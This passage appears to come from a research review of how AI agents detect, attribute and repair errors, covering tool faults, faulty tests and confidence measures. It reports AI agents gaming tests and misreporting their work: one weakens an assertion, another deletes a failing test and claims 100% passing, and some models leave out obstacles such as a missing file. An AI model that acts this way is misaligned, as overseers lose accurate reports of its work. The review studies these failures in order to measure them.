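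The same problem can appear in ordinary work. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer describes asking Gemini 3 Pro to edit nonfiction about recent events. A summary of the model's reasoning showed that it treated the text as a "purely fictional scenario" set in 2025.

In both cases the outside information was true and the false belief about the year came from the model's stored knowledge, so this was a recall error rather than a world error. The model could also have known to doubt that belief. People use language models for months or years after their training data ends, so a model whose data stops in 2024 should expect the current date to be later. Both cases are anecdotes about a model that newer ones have surpassed, and we can't tell from them how often models reject true information.

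Measuring that rate requires researchers to know whether the tool and the model's memory are each right. *MemToC* (2026), a benchmark of 542 factual questions designed for this purpose, first asks the model each question without a tool, then repeats it with a correct tool result, an incorrect one, an error message or no result. When the tool returns an answer, there are four possible combinations, because the memory and the tool can each be right or wrong.

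| | Tool result is correct | Tool result is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer was right | Both sources are right | The model should keep its answer |
| Model's own answer was wrong | The model should accept the result | Neither source is right |

A model can reject a true result by keeping its wrong answer (bottom left cell), or accept a false one by giving up its right answer (top right cell). Counting only how often a model follows the tool would not distinguish these errors. A model that always follows the tool would never reject a true result, but it would accept every false one.

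Prompts and programs that make agents more suspicious should therefore also be tested on correct results. Panthi and Abdelfattah compared 114 pairs of runs on ToolMaze tasks without faults, with one run in each pair using their program and the other not. The program issued false warnings in 14 pairs. In five of these, the agent completed the task only without the program, and in another five it completed the task only with it. The overall completion rate was the same.

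## Whether agents blame the right source and repair the right thing

An agent that notices a failure has to decide whether its information or its own work is to blame. Programming is the everyday task that most closely tests this decision. Coding agents check their work by running tests, and a failed test can mean that either the code or the test is wrong.

### Faulty code or a faulty test

A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. Suppose an agent writes a function that adds a bag fee to a fare, and a test wrongly expects 505 for a fare of 510 and a fee of 95. Correct code returns 605, so the test fails. If the agent blames the code and changes it to return 505, it breaks a working function. If the test instead expects 605 and the code returns 505, an agent that blames the test and changes it to expect 505 hides a real bug.

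A wrong expected value in a test is a world error if someone else wrote the test, because it gives the agent false information about what the code should do. If the agent wrote both the test and the code, a fault in either is its own error. Experiments with agent-written tests can therefore show whether an agent picks the right repair, but not whether it can tell its own errors from the world's.

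*SCGAgent* (2025) describes a system in which a model writes both the code and the tests. When a test fails, the system prompts the model to decide whether the code or the test is at fault. Depending on its answer, the model then revises the code or writes new tests.

In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) let agents choose whether to revise their code or their own tests. The agents, running on GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-Coder, had to write 455 functions for eight existing Python projects. They wrote the tests first and then the code, and could revise either after each run, for up to ten rounds. The researchers judged the final code by the projects' original tests, which the agents never saw. GPT-5-mini succeeded on 78.2% of the functions, DeepSeek-V3.2 on 90.8% and Qwen3-Coder on 59.3%. When the agents could revise only the code, success fell by 2 to 11 percentage points, depending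 on the model. Being able to revise the tests therefore helped, but the gain doesn't show how often the agents were right to blame them.

Yu and colleagues report that agents changed correct code to satisfy a wrong test, or dropped a valid test to accommodate wrong code, in fewer than 10% of the tasks that ended in failure. Because this is a share of failed tasks, it doesn't measure how often agents attributed failures correctly, and it leaves out bad decisions in tasks that eventually succeeded. In most of the failed tasks, the final code passed all of the agent's own tests, because the tests either didn't cover the faulty behaviour or contained the same misunderstanding as the code. The agent failed to detect the error in these tasks, so it had no remaining test failure to attribute.

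Models also differ in how readily they blame the code. In *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026), three models labelled 21%, 46% and 24% of failures as real defects. Researchers would need to know the true cause of each failure to measure how accurate these labels were.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) examines tests written by people other than the agent in SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which agents fix real bugs and each fix is graded with tests from the original repair. Some of these tests check for details that the task never mentions, so a correct fix can fail. After reading the tasks and their tests, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 89% of the tasks whose tests human auditors had found too strict, and only 4% of the tasks known to be sound. These rates give a d' of about 3, which means the models separated the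 two kinds of task well. But the models were outside judges looking for one specific fault, and an agent whose own code has just failed may not do as well.

The judges flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which professional developers had already screened for bad tests. When the researchers relaxed the tests on flagged tasks, 61% of 2,186 failed fixes passed. This is a form of the substitution test, since the code stays the same and only the test changes. Many of the 39% that still failed probably contained errors of their own. Some of the 61% may too, because a relaxed test catches fewer errors.

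An agent that recognises a bad test may still try to satisfy it. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave agents tests that contradicted the task and found that some models forced far fewer of these tests to pass when they had an explicit option to stop and report the error.

### Missing evidence or faulty reasoning

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, come closest to testing whether models can choose between the two sources of error. They used questions about financial reports and questions that require a database query. A retrieval step collected evidence for each question, and a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, answered from that evidence. They labelled a case "external" if the evidence lacked something necessary. If the evidence was sufficient, they labelled the case "internal" when the answer was wrong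 and "correct" when it was right. The matching responses were to search for more evidence, revise the reasoning, and confirm the answer, respectively.

Other models then read each record and diagnosed it, once in the role of the agent that had done the work and once as a critical observer.

| Model | Correct diagnosis, financial reports | Correct diagnosis, database queries | Diagnosis changed with the role (reports / queries) |
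|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 54.9% | 34.8% | 18.1% / 26.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 52.9% | 55.6% | 20.1% / 25.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 43.1% | 34.2% | 52.7% / 32.3% |
| ReTAS (trained for this task) | 71.2% | 61.4% | 12.4% / 21.9% |

Two of the untrained models did little better on database queries than random guessing among the three labels, which would be right a third of the time. ReTAS is a small model that Li and colleagues trained to state the first reaction its role suggests, argue against it, and then decide from the evidence. They rewarded it for correct diagnoses as well as correct answers. Without the reward for diagnoses, its final-answer score was 2.6 points lower on financial reports and 4.3 points lower on database queries. Learning to diagnose failures therefore seems to have helped it repair them.

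The accuracy figures combine detection with attribution. They count a diagnosis as wrong whether the model calls a wrong answer correct or notices the error but blames the evidence for bad reasoning. Missing evidence is also easier to notice than false evidence, because a reader can sometimes see the gap, whereas a false fare of 410 looks normal. The researchers labelled every case with missing evidence "external", even if the reasoning was also faulty. The prompt told the models that they had done the work, but Qwen 2.5 7B had made the errors.

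*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) asked agents about failures in sessions they had taken part in. In one setting, three agents acted as a doctor, a head of rehabilitation and a physiotherapist planning robot-assisted therapy for simulated children. The experimenters planted faults one at a time and in combination, including a false sensor reading from the robot, a pain score misreported by the doctor, and a parent's demand for too many sessions. Each agent reviewed its own part in the session, then voted privately on which components had failed.

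When the agents voted independently, their combined votes identified the faulty components more often than a single outside model that read the whole record. This held for all nine combinations of model and benchmark, with differences of up to 50 percentage points. When the agents saw each other's assessments before voting, they tended to agree on one component, often the wrong one.

These scores are for the group, so they do not show whether the doctor agent recognised its own mistake or the other agents outvoted it. The method for combining votes used the true number of faulty components, which may have given it an advantage in the clinical setting, where that number varied. Every session contained a fault, so the experiment did not measure how often agents blame something when nothing is wrong.

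No published experiment appears to test all four combinations of true or false information with valid or invalid reasoning, and then ask the agent that did the work whether the information or the reasoning was at fault. Li and colleagues knew the cause of each failure but showed models errors they hadn't made themselves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used the agents' own sessions but scored the agents together.

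### Diagnoses by outside annotators

Most figures on why agents fail come from people or models that read the records of the runs afterwards. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks. A language model gave each failure one or more of seven labels. Planning and memory problems became dominant as tasks got longer.

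The researchers checked the labels on 40 runs using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Human annotators agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.61. For a yes-or-no label that applies half the time, this would mean giving the same label in about 80% of cases. The model's kappa with the human labels was 0.84, so it reproduced people's readings well, but people can agree on a wrong cause.

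Even reliable labels may not separate world errors from the agent's own. Wang and colleagues' "environment" category covers both disturbances in the environment and failures to notice them. In one example, the column names in a database change, and the agent keeps using the old ones because it doesn't check again. The label alone doesn't show how much the change and the missing check each contributed to the failure.

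*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that at least one of three coding tools had failed. All three tools used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. The researchers read the logs and traced most failures of the agent-based tools to flawed reasoning and to loops in which the agent kept repeating an unproductive approach. They then added a second agent to review the original agent's work, and the two together solved 24 of 108 tasks that the original agent had failed. This supports their diagnosis, since the bug reports and tests stayed the same, though a second attempt without the reviewer might also have solved some of the tasks.

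Some of those failures may have had another cause. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* flagged 23% of the tasks in the same benchmark, and the tools failed about half of all tasks, so flagged tasks could account for up to about half of their failures. When a log shows an agent trying one fix after another, its reasoning looks flawed, but the agent may have been trying to satisfy a test that rejects correct code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the test and the environment before blaming the agent, by running the same code with one component changed and checking whether it still fails.

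Language models are poor at diagnosing long records without help. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1, the best model they prompted directly, was right only 18.15% of the time. Judging SWE-bench tests was probably much easier because the models had to answer one question about a short text, whereas GPT-5.1 had to find a cause somewhere in a long run. Bi and colleagues also point out that the labels can be wrong, because annotators often mark the first mistake in a run, and a capable agent may correct that mistake and then fail for a different reason.

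These studies also can't show what the agent knew. A run labelled "flawed reasoning" could come from an agent that noticed nothing, one that noticed the failure and blamed its tools, or one that knew its plan was bad but had no better one. To find out which, researchers have to ask the agent or watch how it tries to repair the failure.

### Bias in agents' own accounts

An agent's role can change what it says caused a failure. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failures that could plausibly be blamed on the agent or on something outside it. Each model judged every record twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer, and had to choose between an internal and an external cause.

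Half of the records described two agents working together. In 31 of these 100 records, DeepSeek-V3.2 blamed an external cause when it played the agent but blamed the agent when it played the reviewer. It did the opposite in 8. The corresponding numbers for GPT-5.1 were 23 and 3. Only the role had changed, so the models were more willing to blame outside causes when the failure was supposedly their own. People similarly blame chance for their failures more readily than they credit it for their successes.

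This leaning did not appear everywhere. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent from both positions in 94 of the 100 records of an agent working with a person. It may have learned to avoid blaming users, although the experiment did not test why. The records were designed to have no true cause, so the results show that the models' verdicts were inconsistent, but not how often they were wrong. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that models also judge the same statistical reasoning differently depending on whether it is their own or someone else's.

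In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied how pairs of agents assign credit and blame for shared outcomes. All 800 agents used Llama-3.3-70B. On each trial, each agent in a pair chose one of nine positions. Positions further out offered a larger reward but a higher risk of attack by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of the two choices, and both agents received the same outcome. Each then divided the credit for a reward, or the blame for an attack, on a five-level scale from 0 (all the partner's) to 1 (all its own).

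The agents chose the midpoint of the scale on 74% of trials and never chose 1. On average, they claimed 0.031 more of the credit than of the blame. This gap was 0.081 among 764 people who did the same task.

The smaller gap may not mean that the agents judged more fairly. An agent that always answers 0.5 shows no bias, but its answers contain no information about who was responsible. If midpoint answers were equally common after rewards and attacks, the gap in the agents' remaining answers would be about 0.12. A midpoint answer can also be correct, for example when both members chose the same position. Whether the predator attacked depended partly on chance, but the scale let agents blame only themselves or their partner. The experiment therefore measured how agents share responsibility with a partner, not whether they can tell their own errors from causes in the environment.

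It also raises doubts about whether agents act on what they say about blame. People who gave more weight to their partner's preferences when choosing a position also showed less bias in dividing credit and blame. This link was weaker in the agents and was no longer significant after controlling for the distance between the partners' choices.

### Obstacles that agents leave out

An agent may also say nothing about a problem. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that its two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

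An agent may fail to mention a missing file for several reasons. It may not notice that the file is missing, and carry on as if it had read it. It may notice, finish the task another way, and leave the detail out of its final message. Or it may notice, find no other way to finish, and still present the work as complete. Only the first is a failure of detection, but the three cases can't be told apart from the agent's silence alone. Kraishan's experiment with faulty tools had the same problem, because it counted a fault as detected only if the agent wrote about it.

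The agent's actions can help distinguish these cases. If it searches other folders after the error or tries to reconstruct the file, it has noticed the obstacle, even if it doesn't report it. OpenAI also found that adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. If those instructions were mainly requests for fuller reports, the models had probably already noticed many of the obstacles, since a general instruction doesn't identify the missing file. The instructions may also have made the models check more carefully, in which case some of the improvement came from better detection.

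### Matching the repair to the cause

A repair has to change whatever was wrong. In the fare task, each kind of error calls for a different one.

| Error | Example | Suitable repair | Repair that leaves the error in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| World error | The tool returns 410 instead of 510 | Query again or check another source | Add 410 and 95 again |
| Reasoning error | The agent adds 510 and 95 and gets 505 | Add the same two numbers again | Confirm the fare with another source |
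| Recall error | The agent remembers a bag fee of 45 instead of 95 | Look up the fee or think longer | Add 510 and 45 again |

After a lasting change, repeating a query won't correct an error about the world, so the agent needs another source. To correct a reasoning error, the agent should keep the inputs fixed and derive the answer again without relying on its earlier steps.

An agent should sometimes address a less probable cause first, because some repairs take less effort than others. Suppose an agent knows that its total is wrong and can tell when a repair has worked. It puts the chance of a false fare at 0.69, as in the earlier example, and the chance of a bad sum at 0.31. Checking the fare takes three units of effort and redoing the sum takes one. The expected effort is 3 + 0.31 × 1 = 3.31 if it checks the fare first and 1 + 0.69 × 3 = 3.07 if it redoes the sum first. It should therefore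 redo the sum first, even though it believes the tool is probably at fault, and an observer who inferred what it blames from its first repair would be wrong.

Recall errors have two possible repairs because a model can fail to produce a fact it has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often this happens in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it. They counted a fact as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it without the passage, two in the order of the original text and two in reverse. For example, a model might know where the band Oasis played its first show but be unable to say which famous band played its first show at that club.

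Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without thinking (extra reasoning before the answer) and 11% to 12% with it. Among models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of those they had not encoded. This difference suggests that thinking mostly helps models recall facts they have already encoded.

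Whether an agent should think longer or look a fact up therefore depends on whether it has stored the right value. The benchmark left out facts that change over time, and each of its questions required only one fact from Wikipedia. But an airline can change a bag fee after the model's training ends. If the stored fee is out of date, thinking longer may only help the agent recall the wrong number, so it should look the fee up.

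Even a successful lookup may not correct the answer. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,500 problems in general knowledge, programming and mathematics, each requiring several facts. They tested which of these facts a model lacked, then supplied the correct ones and asked the full question. The added facts helped less than expected, and sometimes the models did worse with them. Sometimes the models didn't use the facts properly, and sometimes they used them but reasoned badly. An agent that fails in this way has repaired its recall error but still has a reasoning error to fix.

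### Detecting, locating and correcting a mistake

An agent that correctly blames its own reasoning may still need to find the faulty step. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested separately whether models could detect, locate and correct errors. Three models solved 500 school mathematics problems, and Li kept the solutions with wrong answers. The models then judged whether each solution was correct. In another test, they tried to correct the solutions, either without help or with a hint about where the error was.

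| Model | Wrong solutions | Detected as wrong | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

The models detected between 10% and 82% of errors, but those that detected more did not correct more. Claude 3 Haiku detected 15 wrong solutions and corrected 43, so it must have corrected at least 28 it had judged right. When asked to check and correct its work, it could apparently solve a problem again without recognising that the first solution was wrong.

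Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but the results show this only for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. DeepSeek-Chat corrected eight solutions with hints and five without, a difference too small to show an effect either way. The models wrote the hints themselves and could point to the wrong step. In *MMErroR*, experimenters marked the faulty step correctly, which helped a little. Wrong hints may therefore explain the losses, but Li did not test correct ones.

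Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's high detection rate may partly reflect a tendency to call any solution wrong. All three models are several generations old, and a single set of arithmetic problems can't show how agents handle errors from tools.

### Right answers after wrong diagnoses

Suppose the fare tool correctly returns 510, but the agent makes a mistake when adding 95 and reports 505. It learns that the total is wrong, blames the tool and fetches the fare again. The tool returns 510 again, and this time the agent adds correctly and reports 605. The agent has corrected its answer but misdiagnosed the error. If it records that the tool is unreliable, it may waste effort on extra checks in later tasks and still not check its addition.

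Repeated attempts can also produce the right answer even if the agent learns nothing about what went wrong. In Li's experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected 67.9% of its wrong solutions within three rounds of checking and solving again, compared with 26.8% in a single attempt.

A similar case appears in the study of missing evidence and faulty reasoning, where GLM-4.6 diagnosed each record either from a single viewpoint or as both agent and observer. With both roles, its final-answer score rose from 64.9 to 66.3 on financial reports and from 50.7 to 54.2 on database queries. But the accuracy of its diagnoses fell slightly, from 43.7% to 43.1% on financial reports and from 35.1% to 34.2% on database queries.

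An agent can also make a failure disappear by changing or deleting the test. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent that replaced a strict comparison in a failing test with a condition that was almost always true. In another case, after several failed repairs, the agent deleted the test and reported that 100% of the remaining tests had passed.

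## Measuring the two abilities separately

An agent can reach the right answer after blaming the wrong source, so experimenters cannot measure attribution from its answers and repairs alone. They have to cause each failure, so that they know its source, and ask the agent to identify that source before it gets any feedback. The fare task shows how such an experiment could work.

### A crossed experiment

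The agent would do the same tasks under four conditions, which combine true or false information with valid or invalid reasoning.

| Condition | Fare the tool returns | Sum in the agent's working | Total if the agent corrects nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 510 | 510 + 95 = 605 | 605 |
| World fault | 410 | 410 + 95 = 505 | 505 |
| Reasoning fault | 510 | 510 + 95 = 505 | 505 |
| Both faults | 410 | 410 + 95 = 405 | 405 |

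When both faults are present, an agent that corrects one and stops will report 505, whichever fault it found. This condition therefore tests whether an agent keeps looking after finding one explanation.

Experimenters can introduce a world fault by placing a layer of code between the agent and its tools, as Kraishan did, and having it change one value without changing the format. The agent also needs a way to notice the change, such as an earlier message that quotes the fare as 510.

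Reasoning faults are harder to introduce. Experimenters can write "510 + 95 = 505" into the agent's own turn and let it continue. They can do this in any task, and they know exactly where the error is. But the model might have given that text a very low probability, so it could detect that the line is unlike its own writing without having to check the sum. An error the model makes itself lacks that clue, and whatever caused the error may mislead the model again when it checks.

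Experimenters can instead collect slips the model makes on its own, by running each task many times and stopping each run at the first invalid step. They should stop there whether or not the model would have corrected itself later. Tsui collected only natural errors that models had left uncorrected, so the correction rate in the original replies was zero by definition. Natural slips are also more common on hard tasks, so a fair comparison would use clean runs of the same tasks. This requires tasks that the model sometimes gets right.

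Where an error appears also affects how a model treats it. Tsui found that models wrote 179.5% more correction markers, such as "Wait", when an error in a school maths problem came from outside than when it was in their own text. On harder problems the difference was 73.6%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. Tool results always come from outside the agent's turn, so an agent might detect more world faults only because it trusts its own text more.

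An agent could also seem to identify the source of an error when it has only recognised the topic. In the table above, every world error is about a fare and every reasoning error is about a sum. Two more kinds of trial would separate source from topic. In one, a calculator tool returns 505 for 510 + 95, which is a world error about arithmetic. In the other, the fare tool returns 510 and the agent copies it as 410, which is a reasoning error about a fare. An agent that blames the calculator for the wrong sum and itself for the wrong fare is not just sorting errors by topic.

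Clean trials are used to measure the false alarm rate, so they should contain no planted fault but otherwise match the faulty trials. Their tool results should pass through the same code as in faulty trials, but come out unchanged. If the experimenters plant faulty sums, they should also replace some correct sums with correct ones worded differently. Otherwise an agent could score well by noticing that someone had edited its text, without spotting the error.

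### Three probabilities before feedback

Before it learns whether its total is right, the agent would give three probabilities: that its inputs are true, that its inference from them is valid, and that its final answer is right. The experimenters can score each one by comparing the fare the agent used with the true fare, redoing the sum with the agent's numbers, and comparing its total with the true total.

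A suitable measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better, and an agent that always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose two agents receive the false fare of 410 and both add correctly.

| | Inputs true (outcome 0) | Inference valid (outcome 1) | Final answer right (outcome 0) |
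|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60%, score 0.36 | 95%, score 0.00 | 57%, score 0.32 |
| Agent B | 95%, score 0.90 | 60%, score 0.16 | 57%, score 0.32 |

Both agents get the same score for the final answer. But agent A has more doubt about the fare, which is the actual problem, and agent B has more doubt about its addition. Each agent's probability for the final answer is the product of its probabilities for the fare and the addition, as it should be if the two doubts are independent and errors rarely cancel out.

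Even averaged over many trials, these scores don't show whether the agent separates the two sources of error. An agent that lowers both of its first two probabilities whenever something seems wrong could predict each kind of error fairly well. A better test uses only trials with a single fault and subtracts the agent's probability of true inputs from its probability of valid inference. This gives +35 points for agent A and −35 for agent B. The difference should be higher after world faults than after reasoning faults, and the AUROC measures how reliably the difference distinguishes them. An agent that reports the same number for both probabilities, as Theron's models nearly did, would have an AUROC of 0.5.

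Asking these questions may itself prompt the agent to check its work. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted a sentence expressing confidence or doubt into a model's reasoning and recorded whether the model then answered alone or used a tool. Across 18 experiments with open models, doubt raised tool use by a median of 20.6 percentage points compared with confidence. Whether a model changed its behaviour on a problem was only weakly related to whether it could have solved that problem unaided. The question "How likely is it that your inputs are true?" is milder than an expression of doubt, but it also suggests a possible fault.

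*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking models for their confidence did not change their accuracy on eight tasks, although it slightly shifted the internal probabilities of base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. These were question-answering tasks, and an agent with tools has more ways to act on any hint it takes from the request.

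*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reduces the risk by asking for confidence only after the model has answered and telling it not to reason. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) also asks for it in a separate request after the answer. For an agent, the experimenters could copy the run when it settles on a total, ask the three questions in one copy, and let the other continue without them. If the agent rechecks the fare more often in the copy with the questions, the questions prompted the extra checks, and only the other copy shows what the agent would have done unprompted.

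### Scoring which source the agent blames

After giving its probabilities, the agent would choose between "the world", "my own reasoning" and "nothing wrong". The table shows invented results for 200 trials in each condition. It leaves out trials with both faults, which would need a fourth answer.

| Condition | "The world" | "My own reasoning" | "Nothing wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| World fault | 90 | 30 | 80 |
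| Reasoning fault | 40 | 50 | 110 |
| Clean | 20 | 10 | 170 |

Either of the first two answers counts as detection, even if the agent blames the wrong source. The agent detects 120 of 200 world faults (60%) and 90 of 200 reasoning faults (45%). It reports a fault in 30 of 200 clean trials, a false alarm rate of 15%. These rates give a d' of 0.25 + 1.04 = 1.29 for world faults and −0.13 + 1.04 = 0.91 for reasoning faults, so the agent is better at noticing world faults.

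Attribution can be scored only on the faults that the agent detected. Of these, it correctly attributed 90 of 120 world faults (75%) to the world and 50 of 90 reasoning faults (56%) to its own reasoning. A tendency to blame the world would raise the first figure and lower the second, so these figures do not by themselves show that the agent is good at recognising world errors and close to guessing on its own.

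Counting hits and false alarms separates an agent's ability to tell the two kinds of fault apart from its tendency to blame the world. The answer "the world" is a hit when the detected fault was in the world and a false alarm when it was in the agent's reasoning. The hit rate is 75%, and the false alarm rate is 44% (40 out of 90).

d' = z(75%) − z(44%) = 0.67 + 0.14 = 0.81

c = −½ [z(75%) + z(44%)] = −½ (0.67 − 0.14) = −0.27

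The agent has some ability to tell the sources apart, but it is biased towards blaming the world. Consistent with this bias, it blamed the world in 20 of its 30 false alarms on clean trials. The estimates are rough because there were so few trials, with 95% intervals of about 0.45 to 1.17 for d' and about −0.45 to −0.09 for c.

Reports should always give attribution scores alongside detection rates, because attribution scores depend on which faults the agent noticed. An agent that flags only the most obvious faults may attribute nearly all of them correctly. If it flagged faults more readily, it would include harder cases, and its d' for attribution might fall. In the invented data, the agent detected and correctly attributed 140 of 400 faults, so it would know which repair to make for only 35% of them.

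### Correcting for the difficulty of the task

The experimenters may also want to know how well the agent's confidence tracks the accuracy of its judgements. Suppose it judges whether each fare is true or false and whether each sum is valid or invalid, and rates its confidence in every verdict. AUROC would measure how well the ratings separate right verdicts from wrong ones. But a higher AUROC for sums than for fares wouldn't show that the agent monitors its verdicts on sums better.

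This is because confidence usually draws on the same evidence as the verdict. When that evidence is weak, even an ideal judge of its own work can't reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC for an ideal judge with an even criterion whose confidence depends only on the evidence behind the verdict.

| d' on the task | Verdicts that are right | AUROC of ideal confidence |
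|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

An agent that makes perfect use of its evidence could still have an AUROC of 0.66 on fares, where its d' is 1, and 0.80 on sums, where its d' is 2. With detection scores of 1.29 for world faults and 0.91 for reasoning faults, the invented agent could reach AUROCs of at most 0.70 and 0.65 if its criterion were unbiased. A gap of 0.05 between its two AUROCs could therefore come entirely from one kind of error being harder to detect.

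Meta-d' corrects for this. It is the d' that an ideal judge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d' by the actual d' gives the M-ratio, which is 1 when confidence uses all the evidence behind the verdicts. In the example, an agent with a d' of 2 and an AUROC of only 0.66 would have a meta-d' of about 1 and an M-ratio of about 0.5. The ratio can exceed 1 if the agent gets new evidence between its verdict and its rating. Liu and colleagues also describe a version that subtracts d' from meta-d' instead.

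Meta-d' assumes a task with two possible answers and evidence that follows two bell curves of equal width. In principle, it does not depend on task difficulty or on a general tendency towards high or low confidence, but *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) cites recent work that has questioned this.

Servajean and Servajean measured the M-ratio in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from a sentence. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each estimate used 20,000 trials for the first task and 10,000 for the other two.

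| Model and task | d' | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5, speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5, missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek, positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Mistral, speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

GPT-5's AUROC varied by 0.15 between tasks, while its M-ratio hardly changed. The last two rows show that the two measures can rank models in opposite orders. DeepSeek had the higher AUROC because it found its task easier, but Mistral used more of the evidence it had. Across all nine combinations of model and task, the M-ratio ranged from 0.65 to 0.90, so the models' confidence was informative but never ideal. AUROC was most misleading in comparisons between tasks, and comparing world errors with reasoning errors requires such a comparison.

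In a separate experiment, the researchers told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. When GPT-5 judged speech against writing, its criterion moved from −0.13 to −1.21 or 1.00, depending on which answer was risky. An agent's tendency to attribute errors to the world may therefore depend on what it has been told about the consequences of each mistake. Experimenters could vary the stated consequences and check whether the criterion moves while the sensitivity stays the same. Sensitivity may also change, since GPT-5's d' on the task with the missing "the" differed by as much as 41% between instructions.

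### Measuring information instead

Meta-d' works for verdicts such as "this fare is false", but not for the total itself. A total can be any number, so there is no two-way choice from which to calculate d'. Some researchers instead treat "right" and "wrong" as the two cases and confidence as the response. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that this fails because d' and meta-d' then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction. An earlier version of the paper used this method.

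Cacioli's replacement asks how much confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right:

meta-I = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is the entropy of correctness, which is 1 bit when half of the answers are right and less when most are right or most are wrong. I is the mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about correctness. If half of an agent's answers are right, and it has high confidence in 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, meta-I is 0.28. The measure is 0 when confidence is uninformative, and it doesn't require normal distributions or a task with two possible answers.

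Cacioli measured meta-I in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which answered factual questions in 224,000 trials. Confidence was the average probability of the answer's tokens, not a number that the model stated. On trivia questions at the standard sampling setting, meta-I ranged from 0.151 for Gemma-2-9B to 0.300 for the base version of Llama-3-8B. If users kept only the most confident half of the answers, accuracy would rise by 26 points for Llama but only 17 for Gemma. In this sample, though, AUROC ranked the models in the same order as meta-I.

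The paper also shows how much these measures depend on correct labels. An earlier version reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. But the automatic scorer had often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, missing 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. With better labels, the relation weakened on trivia questions and disappeared on a second set, and Cacioli withdrew the claim. Experimenters who plant faults know the correct labels for tool results and planted slips, but they would still have to check each step to label the slips an agent makes on its own.

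For the crossed experiment, meta-d' suits the verdicts on inputs and on inference, and meta-I suits confidence in the total. Both measures need far more data than the attribution table does. With 200 trials per condition, an M-ratio estimate would be too noisy to compare the two kinds of error.

### The effect of the confidence scale

The confidence scale an agent uses also changes the result. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions on general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions and to state their confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common scores made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of all its scores. Gemini gave a confidence of 100 in 68.4% of cases and was right in only 79% of those.

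A scale from 0 to 20 worked better for every model. The reported M-ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. Restricting the scale to narrower ranges at the top worked worse. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models' ratings still clustered near the top, and GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell to 0.69.

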